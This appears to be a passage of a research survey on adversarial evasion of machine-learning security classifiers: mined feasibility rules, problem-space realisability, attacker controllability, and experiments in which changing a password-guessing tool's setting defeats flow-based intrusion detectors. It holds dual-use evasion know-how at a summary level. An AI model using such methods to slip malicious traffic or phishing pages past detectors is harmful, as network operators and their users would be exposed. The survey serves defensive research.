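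With sets of one value, a typical clause is "the protocol is UDP, or the service is FTP". Any flow that is neither violates the clause, so the algorithm soon deletes most such clauses when it processes ordinary data, and the remaining list is as permissive as the method allows. Sheatsley and colleagues chose this version to model the least constrained attacker, sacrificing some soundness to accept more records that the algorithm has not seen. In the example with two yes/no features, "every value but one" is the same as "one value", so that list accepted only records the algorithm had seen.

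The algorithm is also practical only for tables with few features, because the number of clauses grows exponentially with the number of features. The researchers therefore reduced NSL-KDD from 41 features to 11, which lowered their classifier's accuracy from 77% to 70%. Learning the rules then took three minutes. The researchers also had to sort continuous values into bins, so a clause can't distinguish two packet rates in the same bin.

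Most new records satisfied all the learned clauses. Sheatsley and colleagues learned 5,874 clauses from the training part of NSL-KDD, and 1.7% of the test records broke at least one. For a dataset of phishing pages, they learned 2,143 clauses, and 0.45% of the test records broke at least one. When they used the full datasets, they learned fewer clauses (5,330 and 1,995), as expected, because extra records can only eliminate clauses.

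Those percentages measure completeness. To assess soundness, the researchers checked whether the NSL-KDD list included rules that human experts would expect. It included the rules that a rejected TCP connection carries zero bytes, at least as this dataset counts them, and that a packet with identical source and destination addresses and ports never gets a reply. But some rules were specific to the attacks in the data. One required connections to a particular service that failed during the opening handshake to be spread across many destinations, because almost all such connections in the data came from attackers probing the network. A different attacker could concentrate on one destination, and the list might wrongly reject that traffic. The researchers checked only examples, so their results don't give an overall rate of soundness.

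### Denial constraints

Ben-Tov and colleagues mined another kind of rule, called a denial constraint, which comes from database research. It names a combination of conditions that may not all hold at once:

for all records x and x′: not (p₁ and p₂ and … and pₘ)

Each condition p compares a value in x with a value in x′, using =, ≠, <, >, ≤ or ≥. To test an altered record, the researchers substitute it for x and a training record for x′.

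Take a table of bank customers that records how many times the bank contacted each one before the current marketing campaign, and how the previous campaign turned out. A denial constraint might forbid two customers from having the same number of earlier contacts but different outcomes. If the comparison record x′ is a customer with no earlier contacts and an outcome of "unknown", the constraint sensibly requires the same outcome for everyone with no earlier contacts. But if x′ is a customer who was contacted once and refused, it wrongly requires everyone contacted once to have refused. The choice of comparison record therefore matters as much as the constraint itself. Ben-Tov and colleagues chose the records that best agreed with the training data.

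They also used soft rules, which may have some exceptions. Their mining program, FastADC, kept a constraint if no more than 1% of the pairs of training records broke it. A hard rule must hold without exception, so one corrupted row, such as the faulty UDP flow above, can eliminate a useful rule that would have been kept as a soft rule. However, soft rules can also reject real but unusual records, and these rejections add up when a list contains thousands of rules.

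Mining produces far more constraints than an attack can use, so the researchers ranked them, favouring those that were short, had plenty of support in the data and had few exceptions. They chose the weights for these criteria by looking at the rankings that different weights produced, so even this automated method involved human judgement.

### Comparing the lists

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared the two kinds of rule on the bank dataset, which has about 45,000 customers. They used 11 features and mined the rules from the training data. They drew 1,500 customers from the test data and measured completeness as the share who satisfied every rule.

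To measure soundness, they took each test customer that a list accepted and made the record impossible by changing a value at random so that it broke one of four reference rules. The soundness score is the share of these altered records that the list rejected. The last column of the table combines the two scores as 2 × completeness × soundness ÷ (completeness + soundness), which is low if either score is low.

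| List | Number of rules | Completeness | Soundness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant clauses | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% | 14.7% |
| Denial constraints, small list | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| Denial constraints, medium list | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% | 81.2% |
| Denial constraints, large list | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100.0% | 25.2% |

The 51,000 clauses accepted almost every real customer but missed more than nine in ten of the deliberate violations. A hundred denial constraints did about as well, so the length of a list is a poor guide to its quality. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Valiant's algorithm, because the researchers used the permissive version with one value per feature, and stricter versions would have taken too long to run.

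Adding denial constraints increased soundness and reduced completeness. The largest list, with 7,000 constraints and 500 comparison records for each, caught every deliberate violation but also rejected 85.6% of the real customers. The researchers used the medium list in most of their later experiments, although it rejected more than 10% of real customers.

### Four reference rules

The soundness scores depend on four rules that Deutch and Frost had published in earlier work:

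| Reference rule | Share of records that comply |
|---|---|
| If the bank had never contacted the customer before, the previous outcome is "unknown" | 100.0% |
| The bank had never contacted the customer before if, and only if, the previous outcome is "unknown" | 100.0% |
| A student is single and no older than 35 | 99.8% |
| An administrative worker has secondary education | 100.0% |

This standard is small, and its rules overlap. The second rule contains the first, so half of the score depends on a single relation between two columns. A list that caught every violation of those two rules and none of the others would score 50%.

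The last two rules exclude records that are possible. A student can be married or 36 years old, and an administrative worker can have a university degree. A list of rules that accepts such a person still loses points for soundness. Experts, it seems, can wrongly generalize from a pattern in one dataset, much as Valiant's algorithm did before it processed an ICMP flow.

None of the four rules involves arithmetic, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the lists check totals, means or rates, which matter most in flow records. The violations were also random, whereas an attacker looks for violations that a list misses. The 100% in the table therefore means only that the largest list caught every random violation of these four rules, and it could still accept other impossible customers.

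Ben-Tov and colleagues found no published reference rules for their phishing dataset and wrote five themselves. One was that the share of a page's links that are empty and the share that lead to other sites cannot add up to more than 100%. Lists of different sizes showed a similar trade-off, and they again settled on 5,000 constraints. When they later tried to build real pages from altered records, they found that the mined list lacked subtle dependencies between the proportions of links. One probable reason is that, to save computing time, they let each condition compare a feature only with the same feature in another record. Such conditions can only approximate a sum of two columns with many separate limits, and the same would be true of "total bytes equal packets times mean packet size".

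### Mining richer rules from network data

NetNomos, a system built by Hè and colleagues, can mine rules that contain sums, minimums, maximums and averages. It gives each column a type, such as time, size or count, to exclude rules that compare bytes with seconds, for example. It then searches for small sets of conditions such that every record satisfies at least one condition in the set. Joining the conditions in a set with "or" produces a rule. The system prioritizes the smallest sets because they make the strictest rules.

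The researchers tested NetNomos against many more than four rules. For each of four network datasets, they compiled reference rules from internet standards and earlier papers, then measured what share of them followed logically from the rules each method learned within 24 hours. NetNomos missed only two rules for one dataset and six for another. FastDC, a method for mining denial constraints, could not express all the reference rules and covered fewer of them.

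That test measures how many known rules a method finds, but not how many false ones it also produces. NetNomos can make the same mistake as Valiant's algorithm. If the data contain only UDP flows and flagged TCP flows, every record satisfies the false rule that all non-UDP flows have a flag, so the rule qualifies.

Mined rules can also be true but pointless, such as "if the source port is 80, it is not 433". Thousands or even millions of formulas may fit a dataset, too many for an expert to read, so Hè and colleagues asked a language model to pick out the meaningful ones. They report that it did so with over 98% precision and wrongly kept less than 0.73% of the meaningless rules. They made the meaningless rules by joining the first half of one good rule to the second half of another and keeping the combinations that still fitted the data. Such rules may be easier to spot than plausible but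 false generalisations.

### Feasible under whose rules?

A "feasible" adversarial input is one that satisfies the rules of the paper describing it. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 44 of the 53 studies they reviewed addressed feasibility, but the definitions ranged from simple limits on types and values to detailed rules for one domain. Thirty-eight studies enforced types, ranges or formats, 33 kept certain features fixed, and 28 enforced relations between features. Only 13 studies did all three.

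The choice of rules can change a result even when the attack and the data stay the same. When Ben-Tov and colleagues replaced a poor list of rules with a good one on the bank dataset, their own attack's feasible success rate fell from about 78% to about 30%. Two papers could therefore report feasible success rates of 60% and 20% for equally vulnerable classifiers. Readers can't tell whether the classifiers differ without seeing both lists of rules and how many real records each one rejects.

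## From a valid record to a real object

Rules constrain vectors, but an attacker has to send traffic, publish a page or distribute a program. An altered record is realisable if somebody can produce a real object that corresponds to it. Validity is a weaker condition. In the earlier example, the flow whose largest packet grew to 1,500 bytes satisfied all four rules, yet no set of ten packets could have produced it. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) note in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* that every record that satisfies the rules can occur in reality if the rules capture all the constraints of the domain exactly. The mined lists in the previous section fell well short of doing so.

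In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) formally described how the two conditions are related. They distinguished the feature space, which contains the vectors a model takes as input, from the problem space, which contains the real objects those vectors represent, such as traffic, programs, web pages or messages.

### The feature mapping and its missing inverse

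A feature mapping φ turns an object z into a vector x = φ(z). For a flow record, φ is the software that computes the columns from the packets. An attack on features starts from x and finds a change d such that the classifier misclassifies x + d. The attacker then needs an object z′ with φ(z′) = x + d. Finding one is the inverse feature-mapping problem, and in most security applications φ has no inverse.

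One reason is that different objects can share a vector. Four packets of 400, 500, 500 and 600 bytes have the same count, total, mean, minimum and maximum as four packets of 400, 450, 550 and 600 bytes. This does little to hinder the attacker, who can use any of the matching objects. The more serious obstacle is that some vectors, like the one with the 1,500-byte packet, match no object.

An attacker can manage without an inverse if φ is differentiable, meaning that the attacker can use calculus to work out how a small change in the object alters the features. This works for a neural network processing an image, but not for software that counts packets, because packets can only be added whole. Attackers then have to search among real changes, and Pierazzi and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In the first, the attacker starts with random changes to the object and uses the classifier's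 responses to decide which to pursue. In the second, the attacker uses an approximate inverse to guess which real change would move the features in a useful direction.

Some researchers have instead designed representations of traffic that have an inverse. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) tested one called PANDA in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. PANDA writes each packet as 235 bits and stacks 235 packets into a square image. Software can decode each row back into a packet. The attack changes only the bits that record the time between packets. It targets an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce benign traffic, which treats traffic it reproduces badly as malicious.

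The altered images misled the autoencoder while they were in memory, but when Bunzel and Siwakoti saved them as packet captures and read them back, the scores returned almost to those of the original malicious traffic. Timestamps in a capture must be in whole microseconds and move forward, so saving the file undid part of the change. The attack also added fractions to entries that began as 0 or 1, so the images in memory probably held values that no bit can have. An inverse that turns images back into packets helps only if the attack stays within the set of images that real packets can produce.

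### Four constraints on a real change

Pierazzi and colleagues describe an attack as a sequence of transformations, T, each of which turns one real object into another. Applying T to the original object, z, produces T(z), which must meet four constraints.

| Constraint | Formal condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | T belongs to 𝒯, the set of changes the attacker can make automatically | The attacker may add calls that do nothing to a program, but may not remove code |
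| Preserved semantics | z and T(z) give the same result on every test in a suite Υ | A malicious PDF still shows its harmful network behaviour when researchers open it in an isolated test system |
| Plausibility | T(z) passes every test in a set Π, which people usually carry out | Developers who read the altered source code believe that a person wrote it |
| Robustness to preprocessing | A(T(z)) = T(z) for every expected preprocessing step A in a set Λ | A tool that strips out unused code leaves the altered program as it is |

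Together, the four form the problem-space constraints, Γ. Only the first concerns realisability as defined above, and it depends on who the attacker is and, in a network, on which packets that attacker controls. The other three are further requirements that a real object can fail to meet. For example, a flow can be real traffic even if it would alarm any analyst or no longer carries out the attack.

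The paper's condition for preprocessing is stricter than its examples. Taken literally, A(T(z)) = T(z) requires that preprocessing change nothing. Yet Pierazzi and colleagues count an attack on speech recognition as robust to MP3 compression, which alters practically any recording. They evidently mean that the attack still works after preprocessing. The journal version, *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]* (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025), lists "absent artifacts" in place of this constraint. The earlier paper uses "artifacts" for traces of tampering that a defender can find without machine learning, such as inserted calls that do nothing.

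An attack can lose most of its benefit in preprocessing and still leave a detectable trace, as the PANDA experiment shows. Bunzel and Siwakoti trained a second detector on the timing bits alone and ran it on traffic they had saved to a file and read back, a step that had removed most of the attack's benefit. The detector flagged 1,323 of 1,342 altered windows (98.6%), with one false alarm among the same number of unaltered ones.

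### Side-effect features

Suppose an attacker wants to change one feature by d. Making that change in a real object may require other changes, which alter further features by e. The classifier then receives x + d + e instead of x + d, where x is the original feature vector. Pierazzi and colleagues call e the side-effect feature vector (they write δ and η for d and e).

The ten-packet flow from earlier has one packet of 1,400 bytes, nine of 400 and a duration of 2 seconds. The attacker wants to raise total bytes by 1,000. The table shows three of the ways to do this, assuming the duration stays the same.

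| Feature | Original | 100 bytes added to each packet | 1,000 bytes added to one small packet | One new packet of 1,000 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total bytes | 5,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Packets | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Mean packet size | 500 | 600 | 600 | 545.5 |
| Bytes per second | 2,500 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Packets per second | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Smallest packet | 400 | 500 | 400 | 400 |
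| Largest packet | 1,400 | 1,500 | 1,400 | 1,400 |

All three versions make the same intended change to total bytes, but each also changes other features. The byte rate always rises by 500, while the mean rises by 100 or by about 45, depending on the version, and the smallest packet may or may not grow.

Formulas can predict these side effects, so methods such as FENCE recalculate dependent columns. Other side effects are harder to predict. A new packet may prompt the other computer to reply, which changes columns the attacker did not edit. In software, a new function call needs valid parameters and may need other code to support it. Pierazzi and colleagues add that inserting the same component into two programs can produce different side effects, so an attacker cannot measure them once and reuse the result.

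Side effects can help or hinder the attacker. Suppose a detector gives the original flow a score of 2 and treats scores below 0 as benign. An intended change that lowers the score by 3 would bring it to −1. If the side effects add 1.5, the real flow scores 0.5 and the detector catches it. If they subtract 0.5, it scores −1.5 and evades the detector by a wider margin. Side effects cannot help if the attack on features has already found the most benign-looking vector that the rules permit, because a real object can at best match it.

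*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a paper on attacks against industrial networks, goes further and credits this account with explaining why success rates in feature space "systematically overestimate realisable ones". That follows for the best possible attack when the rules on features are the only limit. But experiments often add another limit that a real attacker can ignore, such as a maximum number of changed features, and the measured rate can then be too low.

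This is roughly what happened when Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN, an Android malware classifier that records which components an app contains, and a hardened version designed to force attackers to change more features. They added code from benign apps to malicious ones, which also introduced side-effect features. The attack still produced an evasive version of every app it processed successfully, against both classifiers. This excludes the 10.5% to 26.7% of apps, depending on the setting, on which the code-transplanting software failed. The hardened classifier did force the attack to change more features, but this did not necessarily mean larger changes to the apps, so counting features had made the defence look stronger than it was. Most insertions took less than 100 seconds.

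### When a vector guarantees an attack

Pierazzi and colleagues prove two theorems about what an attack on features implies for real objects. Let f(x) be the detector's score for "malicious" minus its score for "benign", so an attacker wants f(x) < 0. Let Ω be the set of rules on feature changes, and let ⊨ mean "satisfies".

The first theorem gives a necessary condition. A real attack exists only if an attack on features exists:

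if some T has T(z) ⊨ Γ and f(φ(T(z))) < 0, then some d has d ⊨ Ω and f(x + d) < 0

The proof starts from an object T(z) that succeeds. Subtracting the original vector x from the object's vector gives the required d = φ(T(z)) − x. This d satisfies Ω because Pierazzi and colleagues assume that any object that satisfies the constraints on objects also satisfies the rules on features.

Mined rules can break that assumption because they also reject some real records, which may include a real attack. An operator can therefore infer that no real attack exists only if the rules accept every real record and no vector that obeys them fools the classifier. Failing to find such a vector in a search doesn't prove that none exists.

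The second theorem gives a sufficient condition, which has two parts:

1. Some d has d ⊨ Ω and f(x + d) < 0.
2. For every d ⊨ Ω, some T has T(z) ⊨ Γ and φ(T(z)) = x + d.

If both parts hold, a real attack exists, because the first gives a vector that the detector gets wrong and the second gives an object with exactly that vector. The second part is hard to satisfy, since every change the rules permit must be achievable through a real transformation that leaves no side effects.

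For example, suppose the rules permit four changes, A, B, C and D, and the detector would miss A and B. If only C and D have real transformations, attacks exist as records but not as real objects. If B has one too, that is enough for a real attack to exist, even though the second part still fails because A has none. Pierazzi and colleagues require a transformation for every permitted change because an attacker who knows them all can build a real object for whichever vector the search returns.

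A corollary applies when the condition holds for only some features. If an attacker can set five features freely without disturbing the others, a search limited to those five will return only vectors that the attacker can build, but it may miss attacks that use the remaining features.

### Images and traffic

Digital images come close to meeting the second part. An attacker can set each pixel independently, and any grid of whole numbers from 0 to 255 is an image file. Quiring (2021) treats images as a special case in which the mapping φ can be the identity, because the pixels are the features. Pierazzi and colleagues classify the mapping for images as not invertible, because they include in it the features that a neural network computes internally. The two descriptions differ only in whether they count those internal features as part of φ or part of the model.

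Even for images, the input an attack calculates may not match what the attacker can produce. Attacks often calculate fractional brightness values, which the attacker must round before saving the file. Quiring points out that many systems shrink images first, to 224 by 224 pixels for one well-known network and 299 by 299 for another, so the attacker's file and the model's input may differ. Printed images are harder still. One attack on face recognition used patterned spectacle frames, which were limited to colours a printer can reproduce, and the attack was not robust to particular lighting or camera distances.

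Flow records are much further from meeting the condition, because each packet contributes to several columns at once. Even when an attack keeps the columns consistent, the condition still requires that every vector the rules permit correspond to a set of packets that this attacker could send and that would get the expected replies.

Even a change with no side effects may not correspond to a real object. Pierazzi and colleagues list e = 0 for attacks on text because swapping one word for another needs no supporting changes elsewhere. But text models represent words as points in a continuous space, and most points in that space correspond to no word, so an attacker who calculates an ideal point must settle for a real word nearby.

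### Turning vectors into phishing pages

Few studies of tabular attacks check whether anyone can build a real object that matches the altered record. Ben-Tov and colleagues did so for phishing pages. They took 11 pages from PhishTank, an archive of reported phishing sites. Their neural network had detected all 11. It used 10 features of a page's address and code, and was 94.7% accurate on ordinary test data.

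For each page, the researchers extracted the features, ran an attack to obtain an altered vector, and tried to change the page by hand to match it. They recorded whether they could make the changes and whether the resulting page evaded the detector. They compared a standard attack from image research, the same attack with Valiant clauses, and three versions of their own method, CaFA. The first respected types and ranges, the second also kept the number of changed features low, and the full version added the mined denial constraints.

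The best result was about 55%, or 6 of the 11 pages, and the modified pages looked the same to a visitor. Both attacks from earlier research did worse. Respecting types and ranges immediately made some vectors practical, since a page's address can't have a fractional number of characters. Changing fewer features also helped.

Adding the mined constraints brought no further improvement. The full version forces its vectors to obey thousands of rules, but for at least 5 of the 11 pages it did not produce a working evasion. The researchers attribute this to the mined list's lack of rules about proportions of links. Changing few features probably works well because the unchanged features keep values that occurred together in a real page, so they still satisfy rules that nobody has written down.

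Attacks succeeded less often with pages, in 6 of 11 attempts, than with vectors. In a separate test on the phishing dataset, 87.6% of CaFA's altered vectors both satisfied the Valiant clauses and fooled the network. The two success rates come from different pages and different lists of rules, so the difference between them does not measure how much realisability constraints reduce success. The sample of 11 attempts is also tiny, giving a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 83%.

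The phishing dataset includes neither the original pages nor the code that computed the features, so Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote their own version of the feature mapping. If it differs from the original, which produced the training data, it may have given the network slightly different values for the same page. A finished page proves that its vector is realisable under their mapping, but a failed attempt does not prove that a vector is unrealisable, because they may have missed a way to build the page.

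### What the tests can establish

The account's other constraints are harder to verify than the existence of a page. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define preserved semantics relative to a suite of tests, but an altered object can pass every test and still fail in a situation that nobody tested. In their experiment, they designed the added code never to run, so the malicious behaviour should have remained intact. They then installed and started the altered apps on an emulator, but could not explore every path through each app.

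Plausibility usually needs human judges, and researchers often substitute something easier. Pierazzi and colleagues compared eleven attacks from different fields. In the studies of text and source code, researchers asked people for their opinions. For malicious PDFs, the comparison lists plausibility as whether a reader program can still open the file. A machine can check that, but the result is little help in predicting whether a person would be suspicious. One study of an attack on Windows programs did not address plausibility. For images, researchers usually rely on a single norm limit to preserve both meaning and plausibility, although an altered picture can keep its meaning and still look tampered with.

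Modifying real objects is also slow. Dyrmishi and colleagues timed attacks on a malware classifier. An attack that modified actual program files took 45.3 seconds per example, while a standard attack on features took 0.002 seconds. They cite the time and engineering work required to explain why most research has stayed in feature space.

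## What an attacker on a network can control

An altered input can correspond to possible network traffic that a particular attacker can't produce. Suppose a server took 40 milliseconds to answer a request, and an altered record shows 10. The record is realisable because a faster server would produce it, but an attacker who controls only the client can't speed up the server. What attackers can produce depends on which machines they control and with what privileges. Someone who has infected a machine inside a network and also runs the outside server it reports to controls both ends of the connection and could arrange the faster reply.

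### From a command to a decision

An attack starts with a program running on a computer, but the detector's model receives only a row of numbers. *What is the Problem Space?* (Verkerken, D’hooge and colleagues, 2026) traces the steps in between.

| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Somebody runs a command or program on a host | The attacker, within the privileges held on that host |
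| Packets | The host sends packets and the other computer replies | The attacker in part; the other computer and the network determine the rest |
| Capture | A router or switch copies the traffic | The network's operator |
| Flow record | Software calculates counts, sizes and times | The operator |
| Decision | The model labels the record | The operator or the detector's vendor |

The attacker's influence ends when the packets leave the host. The router may not record exactly what the host sent, because networks lose, delay and retransmit packets. Editing a stored capture or a flow record assumes access to the defender's equipment. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that an attacker who had taken over the detector could reach every goal more directly than by making subtle changes to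 its inputs.

### Rating features by reach

Researchers who work on flow records usually list the columns that an attacker may change. Zaro used the rule that attackers control what their own host sends and when, but not how the victim responds or how the networking software frames the exchange. Under this rule, flow duration and the gaps between packets count as controllable.

*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) sorts features into three groups by how much control the attacker has over them. Directly controllable features, such as bytes sent, depend only on the attacker's own machine. Attackers can influence indirectly controllable features, such as connection rates, by changing their behaviour over time. Uncontrollable features depend on the remote computer, the network or the monitoring system. Li's attack may change only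 the directly controllable features, which make up 14 of 25 features in one dataset and 25 of 82 in another. Li classes the gaps between all packets in a flow as indirectly controllable, so the attack cannot change those columns, although Zaro's attacker can.

Li reports that 0% of the altered records violate the constraints, but this only confirms that the frozen columns did not change. Li acknowledges that the method does not enforce whole numbers or relations between features, and does not check that the attack still works.

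elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks*, replace the list with a score. It runs from 0, for a feature that an attacker can hardly manipulate without breaking the connection or the attack, to 1, for one that is easy to manipulate. The score is the geometric mean of five components:

PS = (PS₁ × PS₂ × PS₃ × PS₄ × PS₅)^(1/5)

| Component | Value |
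|---|---|
| PS₁: role in the connection | 0 for protocols, addresses, ports and similar fields; otherwise 1 |
| PS₂: number of possible values | 1 above 255 values, falling steadily to 0.5 for two values; 0 for a single value |
| PS₃: correlated features | 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 2^c, where c is the number of correlated features |
| PS₄: access | 0 for a feature of the victim's replies, or of several flows together, that is unrelated to anything the attacker sends; 0.5 if it correlates with several features of what the attacker sends; 1 if it correlates closely with one, or if the attacker can change it directly |
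| PS₅: effect on the whole flow | 0.5 for features such as means, which depend on many packets; otherwise 1 |

Suppose the longest gap between the attacker's packets correlates with three other features. Its PS₃ is then 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8 = 0.5625 and its other components are 1, so its score is 0.5625^(1/5) ≈ 0.89. If the mean gap also correlates with three other features, its score is about 0.78 because its PS₅ is only 0.5. A destination address scores 0 because at least one of its components is 0, which makes the product 0.

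The high class starts at a score of 0.87, which is roughly 0.5^(1/5), so a feature with one component at 0.5 and the rest at 1 just qualifies. UNSW-NB15, a benchmark, has 47 features, of which 18 are in the high class, 4 are in the medium class and 25 score 0. An improved version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 has 88 features, of which 31 are high, 19 are medium and 38 score 0.

These thresholds are judgements, and elShehaby and Matrawy encourage users to recalibrate them. A score of 0 also covers two different situations. In the first, the attacker may have no access to the data, as with the victim's replies. In the second, the attacker can change the data, as with a destination address, but the traffic would then go to the wrong machine.

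The score is mainly useful for defence. When the researchers trained a neural network only on the UNSW-NB15 features that scored 0, its accuracy fell only from 98.83% to 98.79%. On another dataset, they tested an attack that pads packets with random bytes. Before the defence, it succeeded in three of eight combinations of model and protocol, with success rates between 22.5% and 39.4%. Afterwards it never succeeded. This is unsurprising, since padding mainly changes columns that the defended models no longer used. The test is less informative about an attacker whose behaviour also changes the other columns.

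### What the attacker knows and can find out

Attackers also differ in what they know about the detector. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attacker's power over five elements of the target and assume the attacker already controls at least one device inside the network.

| Element | Possible power | How realistic it is |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | None, read or write | Access is unlikely, because the data are on a protected machine or with the vendor |
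| Feature set | None, partial or full | Partial knowledge is realistic, because detectors use similar features; full knowledge is not |
| Detection model | None, partial or full | Knowledge of its internal settings is unlikely |
| Feedback on inputs | None, limited or unlimited | Limited feedback is possible but costly; unlimited feedback requires a copy of the product |
| Depth of manipulation | Traffic or features | Changing traffic is realistic; changing features requires control of the detector's own software |

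The most realistic attacker in this model changes real traffic, can guess some of the features, receives no feedback and has no access to the training data. Such an attacker needs only average skill and little money.

An attacker can't easily tell whether an intrusion detector has flagged their traffic, because it sends its alerts to security staff. Apruzzese and colleagues contrast this with the phishing detector in Google's Chrome browser, which researchers could test by visiting their own pages and checking for a warning. On a network, the attacker might learn something if the system automatically blocks what it detects. Otherwise the attacker would have to get into the alert console or buy the same commercial product. Every test also sends more suspicious traffic, which other defences may detect, so a careful attacker might need days or weeks.

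Apruzzese and colleagues rated the attacks published up to March 2021. Their table has 39 entries, a few of them for different scenarios in the same paper. The attacker changes features in 34 entries and traffic in only five. Seventeen entries assume full knowledge of both the features and the model. Only one, from Aiken and Scott-Hayward (2019), matches the most realistic attacker. Their attack changed the contents of packets and reduced detection from 99.9% to 70%. FENCE, the method of Chernikova and Oprea, appears twice, both times as an attack on features, because it keeps related columns consistent but still assumes an attacker who edits records.

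### The same attack, run differently

Verkerken and colleagues argue that a real attacker would first try the much simpler approach of running the attack slightly differently. They call this a host-space perturbation. Let O be the operations an attacker would normally carry out on a set of hosts H to reach a goal G. A host-space perturbation is any other set of operations O′ that reaches the same goal from the same hosts.

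The attacker gains no extra machines or privileges. An attacker scanning a network quickly could slow down, but could not use a method that needs administrator rights they lack. The definition also assumes that the attacker expects the detector to catch the original operations, but it does not require the new ones to evade detection.

Pierazzi and colleagues transform an existing object under their four constraints. In a host-space perturbation, the attacker generates new traffic instead. The new flow records may differ greatly from the old ones, and the attacker has no reason to keep them similar.

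To find out whether anyone had tested this, Verkerken and colleagues collected 316 papers by following the literature from six well-known works. They kept the 201 that mentioned adversarial attacks, examples or perturbations at least three times, and examined how the changes were made in each. They found none in which the attacker's host ran different commands. The closest was earlier work by Catillo and three co-authors, who delayed packets by changing the host's network settings. This requires administrator rights and also slows the host's benign traffic to the target. Verkerken and colleagues found no threat model that granted such rights.

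Only 12 of the 201 papers, about 6%, collected their own data from a real network. This probably explains much of the gap, since researchers who download a benchmark can't rerun the attack on its machines. The reviewers admit that their starting points may have made them miss some papers.

Researchers still routinely edit features. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) calls this "a standard evaluation protocol" and argues that an attacker could plausibly make changes of the size it tests. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) adds constraints to prevent negative or fractional counts, but acknowledges that these constraints do not guarantee traffic a real attacker could produce.

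### Detection before and after a small change

In their main experiment, Verkerken and colleagues used a well-known tool that guesses passwords for remote logins. They changed one setting, which affects how the tool distributes login attempts across connections. An attacker needs no extra privileges to change it. We call the setting's two values A and B.

They first used corrected versions of two benchmarks, CICIDS17 and CICIDS18, which contain traffic from setting A but none from B. They trained five kinds of classifier on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. To get traffic from setting B, they ran the tool in a network simulator configured to resemble the benchmarks' machines.

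They then repeated the experiment on a home network with more than 35 active devices. They recorded 12 hours of ordinary traffic, ran the tool from one laptop against another under both settings, and trained separate classifiers on each setting. The second column below shows the range of detection rates before the change. The other columns show how much of the traffic each classifier detected from the setting it was not trained on.

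| Training data, plus benign traffic | Before the change | Decision tree | Random forest | Boosted trees | Support vector machine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS17, setting A | 99.3–99.8% | 22.4% | 49.0% | 98.6% | 0% | 0% |
| CICIDS17, all attacks | 99.7% or more | 21.4% | 7.3% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| CICIDS18, setting A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Home network, setting A | Over 99.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 49.0% | 0% |
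| Home network, setting B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

In 17 of the 25 cases, the classifier missed nearly all the attack traffic. Among the exceptions, the support vector machine and the neural network trained on setting B on the home network also caught all the traffic from setting A, so an attacker who switched from B to A would have gained nothing against them. Training on more kinds of attack reduced the boosted trees' detection of setting B from 98.6% to almost zero.

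A further test suggests that, in most cases, the simulator did not cause the drop on the benchmarks. The researchers generated traffic from setting A in the simulator while varying delay, packet loss, corruption and duplication. Nine of the ten classifiers still detected between 73% and 99% of it. The random forest trained on CICIDS18 detected none, so the simulator, rather than the setting, may have caused its failure on setting B. This problem does not affect the home network results, because that traffic came from real machines.

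That test also showed that attacks requiring more privileges are not necessarily more effective. Tampering with network conditions requires administrator rights, and replacing the host's operating system, which the researchers also tried, requires even more control. Yet each defeated only that one random forest. Switching to either of two other password-guessing tools requires no extra privileges and often reduced detection far more. With one of them, detection by the tree-based classifiers fell to 2.1% or less, although the support vector machines and neural networks still caught at least 89%.

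Results for other attacks varied. All five classifiers detected at least 99.9% of the original traffic from one kind of denial-of-service attack, but none of the variants. They still detected between 57% and 71% of the port-scan variants, partly because some of these closely resembled the training data. An autoencoder, a recurrent neural network and a large language model detected none of the changed password-guessing traffic.

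Retraining fixed each known failure. Once the researchers added most of the new traffic to the training data, detection of the rest exceeded 99.9%. But the defender must know about a variant before retraining on it, and there may be many others.

In Zaro, four detectors caught 90.9% to 99.7% of known attacks under the strongest small feature changes tested, but on average only 22.8% to 76.2% of flows from an attack family absent from their training data. Resistance to small feature changes is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch traffic an attacker generates in a new way.

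### Why editing stored traffic gives a different answer

Verkerken and colleagues consider it infeasible to edit stored traffic from one setting by hand so that it accurately resembles traffic from the other. At the packet level, the editor would have to add or delete whole login attempts, along with the packets that open, acknowledge and close connections, and guess which packets the network would have lost or retransmitted.

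Editing flow records is easier, but the results can be badly wrong. The researchers first estimated that one setting would produce about six times as many packets per flow as the other. To imitate each setting using records from the other, they multiplied or divided the packet and byte counts by six and updated the dependent columns, keeping the records valid. They then tested the edited records on classifiers that had been trained on real traffic from the imitated setting and had detected that traffic almost perfectly. The support vector machine and the neural network recognised the imitations, but the three tree-based classifiers detected none.

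A researcher who relied on the edited records would have reported perfect evasion of three classifiers that catch the real traffic. The edit missed most of what the setting changes. In the measured traffic, flow duration differed more than fourfold between the settings, the average gap between the victim's packets by 92%, and the number of acknowledgements by 111%. The researchers knew several columns would change but could not predict which ones or by how much.

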